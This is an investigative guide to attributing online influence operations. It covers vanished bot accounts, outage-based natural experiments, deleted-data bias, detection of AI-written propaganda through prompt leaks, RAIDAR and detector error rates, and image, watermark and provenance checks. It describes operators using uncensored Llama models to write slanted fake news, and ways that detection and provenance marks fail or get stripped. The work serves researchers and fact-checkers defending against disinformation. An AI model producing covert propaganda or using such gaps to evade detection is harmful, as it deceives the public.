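City, University of London's announcement, *13,500-strong Twitter bot army disappeared shortly after EU referendum, research reveals* (2017), reported that the accounts posted almost 65,000 messages in four weeks, with a clear slant towards Leave but some support for Remain. That is fewer than five messages per account, and well under 1% of the tweets in the study. The accounts' disappearance does little to show that so few messages mattered.

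It is also unclear who made the accounts disappear. The 2019 paper allowed that either the person running the bots had deactivated them or Twitter had removed them. *Bots and Trolls*, a later book chapter by Bastos, described them as removed by Twitter's moderators. If that is right, their disappearance is evidence that Twitter enforced its rules after the vote, and the popular belief that an operator destroyed the evidence is wrong. The same chapter puts the botnet at 5% of the users who tweeted about the campaign, but the 13,493 vanished accounts are only 1.7% of the 800,000 users. The 5% figure fits if it also includes 26,538 accounts that, according to the university's announcement, changed suddenly but were not among the vanished.

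The researchers used the accounts' disappearance to help identify the botnet, so it is not independent confirmation that the accounts were bots. The evidence for that has to come from the signs of automation.

Bastos later measured how much of the debate had disappeared from Twitter, using 2,775,789 tweets that 792,663 users had posted in the 13 days before the vote. The method, called rehydration, is to send saved tweet IDs back to the platform and count how many tweets it still returns. By October 2019, 33% of the tweets and 20% of the accounts were gone. Twitter had suspended 16 of the 100 most active accounts, and another 21 no longer existed. More Leave tweets had disappeared than the Remain side had posted in total.

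The paper compares the 33% with about 4% in earlier studies, but those studies followed tweets for only a day or about two months, while Bastos checked after more than three years. Bastos's own estimate of the general baseline, based on Twitter's feed of deletion notices, was nearer 15%. The paper also makes a fairer comparison with 45 other hashtags from the same period, sampling 1,000 tweets from each. The political campaign had lost far more tweets than the others. Influence operations could explain part of that gap, but so could ordinary users who broke the rules in a heated argument or later regretted what they had written. Deleting a tweet also deletes every retweet of it, so one user can remove hundreds of posts by other people.

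Deletions need not have a political motive. *Forex trading and Twitter* (2018) checked which tweets about currency trading, collected over three years, still existed. Most users had deleted nothing, and about 5% had deleted their accounts. Only a third of trading companies had deleted nothing, and the study looked for signs that these companies were protecting their reputations.

*Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) examined more than a billion deletions by over 11 million accounts and found that a small fraction of the accounts deleted large numbers of tweets every day. Some did this to get around Twitter's posting limit, which let them publish more than 26,000 tweets a day. Others worked in coordinated groups that repeatedly liked and unliked the same posts, which could push those posts up in Twitter's rankings before they were deleted. These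 accounts can stay online, so an investigator who looks only for deleted, suspended or silent accounts will miss both tactics.

### How many would have gone anyway?

Suppose the student had also saved the ID numbers of 1,000 other accounts that shared *Courier* articles during the campaign but were not included in the platform's takedown. Six months after the vote, she finds that 400 of them are gone. For comparison, she checks 1,000 ordinary accounts that she had matched to the suspects at the time, and finds that 150 of those are gone too.

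The suspect accounts vanished at 2.7 times the ordinary rate, a difference of 25 percentage points. With groups this large, the margin of error is about four points either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But at the ordinary rate, about 150 of the 400 missing accounts would have vanished anyway, and the student can't tell which ones. If the committee published all 400 names as suspected fakes, it would probably accuse many real people.

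The figures don't give the number of fake accounts either. Suppose that a share *f* of the 1,000 is fake, that every fake vanished, and that the real accounts vanished at the ordinary 15%. Then:

*f* + 0.15 × (1 − *f*) = 0.40

This gives an *f* of about 0.29, or 294 fakes. But perhaps only 40% of the fakes vanished, because the operator abandoned the rest and the platform never noticed them. In that case all 1,000 accounts could be fake, and 400 would still have disappeared.

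Deleted, suspended and silent accounts could also all have belonged to real people. People who share angry articles about a port may differ from the comparison group in ways unrelated to deception. They may have opened accounts just for the campaign and lost interest after it, or moved to another platform. Some will have been suspended for insulting somebody. Opponents may have organised to report them, or a sweep against commercial spam may have caught them by mistake. That last cause can be hard for an outsider to rule out, as with X's removals of 2026, because X published no full lists of the accounts it removed.

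The strength of this evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how the student chose the 1,000 ordinary accounts. If she took them from the island's general users, the comparison is weak. She should have matched them to the suspects on age, posting rate, language and interest in the port, and ideally included fierce campaigners on both sides. If 30% of the matched accounts had gone after six months, the excess would shrink from 250 accounts to 100.

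She should also avoid influencing the result. If she had sent her list to the platform and it had suspended accounts because of it, the 40% would partly measure how far the platform trusted her. This problem is most severe for the *Courier*'s original 300, because the platform removed every one of them. The committee can infer from the removals that the platform reached a judgement about those accounts, but it still has to ask what evidence the platform relied on.

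The timing of deletions is more useful evidence than their number. Deletions scattered over six months look like ordinary turnover. If 200 owners deleted their accounts within one hour on the night of the vote, and hardly anyone in the comparison group did, the owners would be unlikely to be independent campaigners. The student would need to have checked often enough to place the deletions within that hour, since a single check after six months would show only that the accounts had disappeared at some point in between.

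### The Yandex strikes

Internet outages offer a different test, because the operator doesn't choose when they happen. If an account that claims to belong to a nurse in Dundee is really run from another country, it may go quiet when that country loses its connection, while people who really live in Dundee keep posting. Researchers call this a natural experiment. Many people tried it in October 2026, but did it badly.

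Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, the company that runs Russia's main search engine. Within a day of the third strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, reported that week in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* that six of the most shared posts drew 6.3 million views in total. *The Probably Fake Russian Troll Exodus* (Heer, 2026) lists a political scientist, a historian and several journalists among those who spread the story.

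The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in which "bot" traffic from Yandex's network fell to 0.4% of its recent peak. The fall was real, but the bots were mostly Yandex's search crawler, which reads web pages so that the search engine can index them. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, explained that Cloudflare counts automated visits to websites by operators it has verified. Cloudflare can hardly measure social bots, which imitate people on social networks. One version of the chart, with 674,000 views, had a Reform UK logo beside it, although it contained no data about the party.

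Graphika checked the claims against the online communities it already tracked. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. Graphika also found that none of the communities named in the posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

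The most widely viewed claim about the AfD came from Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, whose chart showed activity falling by 30% and then by 56%. The chart listed no platform or source. A 56% fall would have left about 18,500 posts on that Sunday, less than half the number Graphika counted, so Graphika's figures rule out a fall that large.

A smaller network could have gone silent without anyone noticing. Accounts in these communities averaged about 40 posts on the earlier Sunday, so 30 average accounts would have produced some 1,200 posts, or 3% of the total. Their absence would not have stood out amid swings of up to 38%. To detect it, an investigator would need a list of the 30 accounts from before the strikes. The test also depended on Russian operators using Yandex's data centres, which nobody had established. Operators who used other servers would have kept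 posting, so the result doesn't show that the AfD communities were free of Russian accounts.

Researchers cannot quickly settle such questions with platforms' own data because, as Holnburger noted, platforms frequently reject their applications under Article 40.

### The Iranian shutdowns

The comparable claim about Iran in 2025 is better supported, mainly because researchers had identified the accounts before the outage. Clemson University's *Hiding Under the Kilt* described a network of more than 80 accounts that had made about 250,000 posts. The accounts posed as ordinary British users, many of them supporters of Scottish independence. The Clemson team concluded in 2024 that Iran's Revolutionary Guard or someone working for it probably ran them. UK Defence Journal's *Dozens of pro-indy accounts go dark after Israeli strikes* reported that dozens of these accounts had stopped posting on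 12 June 2025, as Israel began its attack on Iran.

Without the earlier list, the silence would be much weaker evidence. Suppose 100,000 accounts discuss Scottish independence and 1% of them happen to begin a two-week break in any given week. A search for accounts that went quiet during the attack would then find 1,000 innocent ones.

Cyabra, which sells software for detecting fake accounts, made a larger claim in *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran's Influence Operation* (2025). It reported that hundreds of profiles went silent on 13 June and came back 16 days later promoting Iran. It attributed the silence to an attack on Iran's power grid and wrote that the episode "left little room for doubt". By January 2026 a figure of more than 1,300 fake profiles was circulating, which The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent Iran cut net* traced to Cyabra through The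 Times. The case is strong for the dozens of accounts that Clemson had already listed, but for the rest it depends on how well Cyabra's software tells fake accounts from real ones.

The dates fit less neatly than either organisation suggested. Belson's *Shutdown season* uses Cloudflare's traffic records to date the outages. Iran cut connections for two and a half hours on 13 June and again for some hours from 17 June, but the near-total shutdown began only on 18 June. Some traffic returned on 21 June, and levels were back to normal on 25 June. Cyabra's accounts went quiet about five days before the long shutdown and came back about four days after it ended, so lost internet access can't fully explain their silence. Operators in Iran might still have stopped because of the war itself, if they had fled, lost power or received other work. That explanation also points to Iran, but less firmly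 than a matching internet shutdown would.

Monitors also disagree about when Iran was offline. UK Defence Journal cited another monitor, NetBlocks, which put connectivity below 5% of normal by 14 June. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. In June 2025 Iran cut its international traffic by about 90% but left its networks' routes visible to the rest of the internet, so it still looked connected to conventional monitoring systems.

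*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) describes similar problems in measuring the two shutdowns of 2026. After each one, a common scan of the internet counted about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before. Most of the extra machines did not exist; equipment at Iran's international gateway was producing the replies. Some networks that seemed to have survived the shutdown had been using foreign connections that never passed through the gateway. An investigator who wants to match an account's silence to an outage should use several kinds of measurement to date the outage, and settle on the dates before looking at the account.

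The case for an Iranian link is stronger because the accounts went silent more than once. UK Defence Journal reported that several of the same accounts stopped posting within hours when Iran cut its connections again on 8 January 2026. One of them, "jake", had posted that day that the United Kingdom had ceased to exist in the hearts of Scots. Anyone with a dated record of the accounts' posts could also check whether they stopped during the much longer shutdown from 1 March to 26 May.

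The best corroboration came from location data rather than timing. Later in 2025, X began to show limited information about where accounts came from. UK Defence Journal found that the accounts it had been following were all connected through Iran's version of the App Store, while routing their traffic through servers in the Netherlands. Real Scottish campaigners would have little reason to do that, especially as a group. This is good evidence that people in Iran ran these accounts, although it doesn't identify their employer. The timing evidence still lacks a comparison group, because neither UK Defence Journal's articles nor Cyabra's summary gives a figure for how many ordinary independence supporters also went quiet that June.

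### What late datasets leave out

Investigators who begin collecting after the deletions can study only the posts that remain. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) names this problem. Deletion is rarely random, so the remaining posts may not resemble the original set as a smaller random sample would.

Suppose the port campaign produced 10,000 posts, 4,000 for Yes and 6,000 for No, and 2,000 of the No posts came from the *Courier*'s network. The platform removes the network, and ordinary deletion takes 15% of everything else. A researcher who arrives in month eight finds 3,400 posts on each side. She would naturally write that the online debate was evenly split, although No posts originally outnumbered Yes posts three to two. The Brexit data lost so many Leave tweets that it would similarly lead a latecomer to underestimate Leave's share of the original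 posts.

Removing accounts and posts also destroys evidence of exposure. When a tweet was removed from Twitter, its retweets disappeared too, including those by real people who had found it persuasive. Someone investigating later could therefore wrongly conclude that the operation's accounts mostly interacted with each other, because the platform's clean-up had erased the traces of the people it reached. Bastos contrasts this with older propaganda such as leaflets and newspapers, which stay in circulation after the people behind them have been caught.

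Platforms' own releases do not fully fill the gap either, because they cover only the accounts the platform detected and may omit the ordinary conversation around them. The Centre for Digital Policy's *Data Access and Disinformation* raises the related complaint that platforms track operations in real time, while outside researchers cannot know what they are missing.

A researcher can still estimate a range for a network's share of a campaign when some posts are missing. Suppose that a third of the posts are gone and that 10% of the surviving posts come from a suspect network. If none of the missing posts came from the network, its original share was about 7%. If all of them did, its share was about 40%. Publishing only the 10% figure would hide that range. To narrow it, she needs data collected during the campaign. Even a list of post IDs without the text would let her take a random sample,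 look up each post and measure how much is missing from each side.

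## How can archived text and images be shown to be AI-made?

Prompt leaks show that a chatbot wrote two of the *Courier*'s 140 archived articles. The other 138 may have been written by the same chatbot, written by a person, or copied from other people's work. The AI company's logs may have expired, and the committee doesn't know which company to ask, so it has to work from the articles.

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem on a larger scale in *Propaganda Forensics*. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets. The sites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented scandals about Ukraine and its Western supporters, largely through a network of imitation news sites known as CopyCop. Domains were already going offline during the collection, so the team collected what it could still reach. All 84 sites have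 since shut down. For comparison, the press group SIPA Ouest-France supplied 2,385 articles by human journalists, from 12 sources, covering similar subjects in the same twelve months.

### What the operators forgot to delete

The team first had a language model, Qwen3.6-35B, check every article for prompt leaks, meaning text that looked like leftover instructions or chatbot replies. It flagged some on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the text included the writing model's comments on its own task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron. Another 81 contained a claimed identity, typically that of an expert with over 30 years of experience, and most of these came from a single site. Another 42 contained stray English, from whole summaries to hybrids such as "Toutef however".

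The three groups add up to 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, so the direct evidence covers far fewer articles than a reader might assume from the figure of 50 sites. The count is also approximate, because nobody checked Qwen's labels against the judgement of human readers. The stray English group looks weakest, because one of its examples, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is also a stock line in a common WordPress subscription form, which can appear under human-written articles too.

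One article, about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, opened with a ten-point checklist of how the model had followed its instructions. The operator had asked it to extract an article, rewrite it in French, change it while keeping the essence, and leave out any mention of other media. It also had to condemn Macron, Zelenskyy and Ukraine's military leadership, emphasize France's economic problems if the original raised them, speak well of Putin, and add no people the original had not mentioned.

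This list is more useful to an investigator than any statistical test because it proves that the article was AI-made and shows the slant the operator wanted. It also names media the model removed, including *Le Point* and Britannica, so an investigator can search for the original. But the list is the model's restatement of its instructions, and the operator may have worded the prompt differently.

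To see whether similar instructions lay behind the other articles, the team compared the Storm-1516 collection with the press collection. On average, 11% of sentences in the Storm-1516 articles contained a quotation, against 32% in the press articles, which is consistent with an instruction to leave out other media. The Storm-1516 articles were also more negative, and grew more so towards the end. But Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in several ways, since one is propaganda from 84 fake sites and the other is journalism from 12 real sources. A human propagandist who followed the same ten instructions would probably produce similar figures.

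CopyCop's American sites made the same kind of mistake. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes an "exclusive" that a site called Silver City News published about a planned Russian attack. It ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". A rewritten exclusive is hard to explain innocently. Careful operators delete such phrases, so a site without leaks may be just as automated. Leaks are also easy to forge in a screenshot, so the committee should rely on a web archive's copy of the *Courier*'s two leaks rather than on an image that a Yes campaigner sent in.

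### Copied sentences, and the day the copying stopped

The French team's second method counts how many of an article's sentences also appear in another article in the same collection. After excluding duplicates, the team found that nearly 10% of the Storm-1516 articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. Icard and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence of automated production, but it is weak on its own because people can also copy and paste sentences. Shared text is better evidence of coordination between sites, although news agencies also sell identical text to many legitimate newspapers.

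The operators of DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet, copied articles before they adopted AI. The site was part of a Russian operation and helped to spread the false story about Zelenskyy's yachts. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, a Clemson team that included Warren and Linvill, downloaded the site's posts after identifying it but before its public exposure in December 2023. They used the interface that WordPress sites offer to other software, which gave them each post's full text, time of publication and automatically assigned number. Judging by the sequence of numbers, only a handful of posts seemed to be missing.

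Until 20 September 2023, the team could trace every story, word for word, to one of a few other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American outlet, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had done little more than put DCWeekly's name on the copied stories. From that date, searches for the articles' sentences found no match, but the team could often still match the facts and quotations to a story that another site had published the same day with the same pictures. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views did not necessarily reflect those of Fox News.

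The wording shows when the change happened, but without the notice to show its cause, a sceptic could argue that the site had hired someone to rewrite its stories.

Once they had a date for the switch, Wack and colleagues compared the site's output before and after it, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. They took the earlier rate from the site's busier months, because output had fallen in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that something else inside the operation had changed at the same time. Other leaked notes indicate that the model also scored possible source stories, giving one Fox News article 75 points for importance, which presumably helped the operators choose what to run.

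The committee can't repeat all of this, because any such interface went offline with the *Courier*, but it can still search the web for sentences from each of the 140 articles. If the early articles are copies and the later ones share only facts and pictures with other sites, the *Courier* probably changed its methods partway through the campaign. Archive timestamps would date the change only roughly.

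### Which model wrote it?

The third method in *Propaganda Forensics* tries to identify the model. It relies on a technique called RAIDAR, which assumes that a language model asked to improve a text will change less of it if a language model wrote it in the first place. The team gave every article to seven models, with seven prompts such as "Polish this text in French", and scored how much of the original survived:

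score = 1 − lev(*t*₁, *t*₂) / max(|*t*₁|, |*t*₂|)

Here *t*₁ is the original, *t*₂ is the rewrite, and the vertical bars mean length. The term lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If 400 edits turn a 1,600-character article into a slightly shorter rewrite, the score is 1 − 400/1,600, or 0.75. An unchanged text scores 1.

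Recorded Future had already concluded that CopyCop's operators ran uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on their own servers. If that was right, the three Llama models among the seven tested should have edited the Storm-1516 articles less than the press articles, and all three did. Mistral, which nobody had suspected the operators of using, showed the same pattern even more strongly, and so did Zephyr, which is built on Mistral. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma edited the Storm-1516 articles more.

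These results make Llama 3 a plausible source, but not the only one. The score reflects how much a model changes a text when rewriting it, and two families of models may be similar enough that one changes little of the other's text. Text from a Llama model could therefore score high when Mistral rewrites it, and the operators may also have used both. The test also ranks only the models included in it, so if the real source was an eighth model, one of the seven would still have ranked first. Adding models takes a lot of computing time, an average of 95.5 hours each on a high-end graphics processor.

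The test may also have picked up style rather than authorship, because vague articles with few quotations may give any editor less to do. The Gemma result counts against the simplest version of this objection. Either way, the effect was small, with the collection an article came from accounting for only about 2% of the variation in scores. A difference that size can show up clearly across 5,000 articles and still be useless for deciding who wrote any one of them.

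The rest of the evidence for Llama comes from the operators' carelessness. An article on a CopyCop site in February 2025 contained a model's statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future considered a Llama model with a March 2023 cutoff the closest match, while noting that models can be inexact about their own cutoffs. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer in Moscow who very probably runs the sites, told a roundtable there in January 2025 about an uncensored version of Llama. French television also showed one of his scripts calling Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Recorded Future named the two most popular uncensored versions as likely candidates, but this is an informed guess. The network's use of Llama models is fairly well established, more by what Dougan said and showed than by the articles.

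### What a detector score means

For articles without leaks, investigators often turn to AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a text was machine-written. Most of them score each text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors measure predictability. Language models tend to pick likely words, so the detector runs the text through its own model and averages how expected each token (a word or part of one) was. Binoculars, for example, compares the text's predictability for two related models. Other detectors, such as Pangram, are models trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing.

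An average of ten tokens is much noisier than an average of two hundred, so short human texts land far from the typical score by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to the false positive rate, the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags. If a developer sets the threshold using texts of *n*₀ tokens, the rate for texts of *n* tokens is:

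false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n*₀))

In this formula, *z* is the distance from the average human score to the threshold, in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. For a 1% false positive rate, *z* is 2.33. On texts a quarter as long, the square root halves *z* to 1.16, and the false positive rate rises to about 12%.

The formula assumes that human texts of every length have the same average score. That holds for Binoculars, which the researchers tested on encyclopedia entries, news and product reviews, with AI text from two small open-weight models. They aimed for a 5% false positive rate.

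| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged, threshold set at 200 tokens | AI texts caught, threshold reset for each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Resetting the threshold for each length brings the false positive rate back to about 5%, but the detector then misses most of the AI text. A simpler detector did worse. At 10 tokens, it caught 3.7% of the AI texts and flagged 4.8% of the human ones, which is no better than chance. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should return no verdict at lengths where it catches too little AI text. When they required a detector to catch 80% of AI text, none qualified at any length up to 200 tokens, about 150 English words.

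Detector results also depend on the type of writing. At 50 tokens, the same simple detector flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news because it applied one threshold to both. Janga and Zhan also cite a 2026 comparison of 13 detectors in which false positive rates ran from 0% to 100%, and earlier findings that detectors flag people writing in a second language. The committee can therefore learn little from a vendor's headline error rate about how the product would perform on the writing of islanders arguing about a port.

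Commercial detectors do much better on long texts than on short ones. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so every flag was a mistake. Both had very low false positive rates when the researchers counted only the label "AI" as a flag. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts. The researchers could not measure how much AI writing the detectors missed, since nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

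Social media posts are harder to identify as AI-made, and most of what the *Courier*'s 300 promoters published was probably short. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors on the results. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI post higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their best detector reached 0.97 on new posts of the same kind, but 0.71 on posts from real Twitter bots, which were not in its training data. Binoculars scored 0.55 on the Twitter posts.

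Averaging the scores of all the posts by one account improved detection. The team's best detector for that task reached 0.99 on the Twitter bots, and about 0.97 with only 20 posts per account. Those bots were easy to detect because they predate today's models and had leaked their own prompts, which is how researchers found them. In the team's other tests, text from a larger model was harder to detect. Averaging still helps, but the committee can't use it because the student didn't save the promoters' posts.

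### 2,780 flagged posts

Even a good detector can produce misleading results if AI-made posts are rare. Suppose an investigator has 100,000 posts from a campaign, and AI wrote 2% of them. Her detector catches 90% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. Both rates are far better than the short-text results above.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 posts are AI-made, and a detector catches 1,800 of them. It also flags 1% of the 98,000 human posts, or 980. About 35% of the 2,780 flagged posts were written by people. An investigator who published the list would falsely accuse the people who wrote those 980 posts, and she couldn't tell which posts they were. With the figures for Binoculars at 50 tokens, the detector would catch about 430 AI posts and flag 4,900 human ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be right.

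The same flags can still give a good estimate for the whole collection. If *p* is the true AI share, *s* the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *q* the share of posts flagged, then:

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), and so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the investigator's numbers, that is (0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 2%, which is correct. She can subtract the roughly 980 mistaken flags from the total even though she can't identify any of them.

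This works only if she knows the error rates for posts like hers. With the same number of flags, the estimated AI share would be 2.5% if the true false positive rate were 0.5%, and 0.9% if it were 2%. At 2.78%, the flags would be consistent with no AI posts. The smaller the true AI share, the more the estimate depends on the false positive rate, which she has probably taken from someone else's test.

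The best way to find a detector's false positive rate is to run it on old text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which covers 5.1 million web pages saved between 2019 and 2026. Hardly any pages from before 2022 contained AI text, so nearly all flags on those pages were errors. This let the researchers estimate a separate false positive rate for each language, site type and text length. They estimated detection rates from collections of known AI text. After correction, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with a margin of about one percentage point. They only used pages with at least 500 characters of text, which avoids the worst of the short-text problem.

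Detection rates also depend on language. Binoculars caught only about 15% of the AI text in a non-English test set, so an investigator who applied English error rates to French or Romanian pages would badly undercount the AI text.

The committee could apply the same method to the *Courier*. Suppose a detector flags 112 of the 140 articles, and also flags 2% of the island newspapers' articles from before 2022. If the detector catches 90% of AI articles, the formula gives an AI share of (0.80 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 89%, which is about 124 articles. If it catches only 80%, perhaps because the operator used a newer model, the estimate rises to all 140. The committee could write that AI probably produced most of the archived articles. It could not say which ones, apart from the two with leaks, and it could not apply the estimate to articles nobody archived.

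The figure would not be strong evidence of wrongdoing either. Visokay and colleagues put the share of AI pages at 27.5% on the least connected sites in the web sample, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages.

### Images and video

Fake images and videos aren't necessarily AI-made, though people often treat the two as the same thing. VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign interference online, analysed 77 operations by Storm-1516 in a report published by SGDSN, the French defence and security secretariat. It found probable AI-generated faces and voices, but also doctored invoices and forged newspaper pages. VIGINUM believed that in more than half of the operations, the operators had recruited people to read a voiceover, play a whistleblower or act out a scene. One woman who claimed to work at Cartier in New York was apparently a student who had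 lived in St Petersburg. An AI detector that cleared her video would have been right, even though the video was deceptive.

Operation Overload raises the same difficulty. This Russia-linked campaign sends fact-checkers and newsrooms invented material to verify, aiming to use up their time, and has targeted more than 800 organisations. One of these organisations used a set of forensic tools to test 106 images from the 339 emails it had received. About 83% of the images were meant to mislead, but the tools classified only 34% as wholly or partly AI-generated.

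The analysts had three sorts of evidence to work with, and each failed on some images.

Image classifiers are trained on real and generated pictures, and their scores have the same weaknesses as text scores. The analysts labelled an image "likely AI-generated" if the classifier was undecided but gave a probability of 55% or more. A picture of graffiti, supposedly from the German newspaper *Die Welt*, scored 64%, and one of a fly swatter decapitating Zelenskyy scored 68%. Scores like these would be weak evidence by themselves. A Ukrainian fact-checking group exposed the fly swatter picture by finding that the supposed artist had never made it, and that finding does not depend on the classifier.

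Other tools look for edited regions in a picture. A photo of graffiti reading "UKROTTEN" scored below 50% for AI, but the forensic tool showed that someone had digitally added the graffiti to an ordinary photo of a building. In another image, someone had added a crossed-out Ukrainian emblem to a podcaster's clothes. Both pictures were manipulated, but apparently not with AI.

Searching for an earlier version can settle cases that no classifier can. Reverse image search may find an older copy of a picture that shows what somebody changed, or that the photo comes from another place and time. Investigators can check the story behind a picture in a similar way. One Overload image presented a blurred man as a Ukrainian who had lived with his mother's corpse to collect Polish benefits. The real case concerned an Austrian, and newspapers had reported it in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion.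 A failed search proves much less, because neither a generated face nor a private photo that no search engine has indexed would produce a match.

Investigators also used to rely on visible mistakes. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* traces how these have changed. GANs, the older generators behind many fake profile photos, produced mismatched glasses, odd collars and meaningless backgrounds. Diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing random noise, mostly fixed these faults but introduced subtler ones, including strange hands, misspelt words, irregular fabric patterns, and skin and lighting that look too perfect. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes too. A six-fingered hand is still good evidence of AI, but the absence of such mistakes is not evidence that an image is a real photograph.

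Comparing images across accounts is more reliable. In a covert campaign that Meta and OpenAI attributed to the Israeli marketing firm STOIC, DFRLab found slightly different pictures of the same invented men on several X profiles. It suspected they were made with Midjourney, which returns four pictures at a time, so finding two or three versions of a face suggests that other accounts may be using the rest. Such a set is evidence of coordination as well as AI origin, because unrelated people don't share a synthetic face by accident. Operators also sometimes leave a generator's visible mark on an image, as on three fake Moldovan Facebook profiles whose pictures still had the mark that the image generator DALL-E 2 puts in the corner.

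Video gives investigators movement and sound to check, but a fake can mislead them by showing a real person's face. In October 2024 Storm-1516 published a video in which a man accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of sexual assault. The man's name belonged to a real former pupil of the school where Walz had taught. VIGINUM called the video a probable deepfake, possibly built from photos on the former pupil's social media accounts. A search of the name or face would have led to a real person, which a careless investigator might have taken as confirmation. The investigator also needs to ask him whether he made the accusation.

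The committee's 40 screenshots are poorly suited to most of these tests. Profile photos in screenshots are tiny, and each resave removes some of the fine detail that classifiers and editing detectors depend on. But whoever took the screenshots may still have the links, and an archive may hold the full-size pictures. The committee could then compare the promoters' faces with each other and search for the "local nurse" photo to see whether somebody else has been using it for years.

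## Do watermarks and provenance records last long enough to help?

Prompt leaks and detector scores rely on accidental traces, but many AI companies now also mark their output on purpose. They attach a signed record to a file, hide a pattern in its pixels or sound, or leave a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A surviving mark is much stronger evidence of AI origin than a detector score, but most marks are gone months after a campaign, and much of the material never had one.

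### Signed records

The main standard for signed records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users usually see it under the name Content Credentials. When a camera, editing program or image generator that follows the standard saves a file, it writes a manifest listing what made the file, what edits followed and whether AI took part. The manifest also includes a hash, a short code computed from the file that would come out different if anyone altered it. The software signs the manifest with a private key and encloses a certificate showing whose key it is. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature with free software. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do this in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's programs and many image generators now do it too.

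A valid signature doesn't show that a picture is genuine. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that the C2PA specifications guarantee only two things. Checking software can detect tampering with the manifest, and it can detect changes to certain parts of the file but not to others. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature can't reveal events nobody recorded. The manifest is a statement by an identifiable company or device, so how far it can be trusted depends on that source. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates behind its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture it hadn't taken.

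If a promoter's profile photo still had a manifest naming an image generator, the committee would have very strong evidence that the photo was AI-generated, and might also learn when it was created. But the manifest is stored separately from the pixels and a screenshot doesn't copy it, so the committee's 40 screenshots won't contain any manifests from the original images. Re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest too. Indicator, an outlet that investigates online deception, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform was enough to lose the metadata.

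The *Courier*'s own website is a better place to look. Web archives generally store an image file as the server sent it, so if the operator uploaded a generator's file unaltered, the archived copy may still have its manifest. Many sites also publish shrunken versions of each picture, which usually lack the manifest, so the committee should look for the full-size file.

### Patterns in pixels and sound

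An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. The best-known system is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. For images, it uses two neural networks trained together. The first changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the second learns to find those changes, even in cropped or compressed copies. For sound, SynthID converts the recording into a spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time), marks the spectrogram, and converts it back. For video, it marks the individual frames.

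OpenAI's image models, like Google's, use the SynthID watermark, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). *SynthID AI Watermark Hits Google Search and Chrome at I/O 2026* (2026), a post by the software vendor MagicShot, lists cropping, filters, lossy compression, MP3 encoding and speed changes among the changes the watermark survives.

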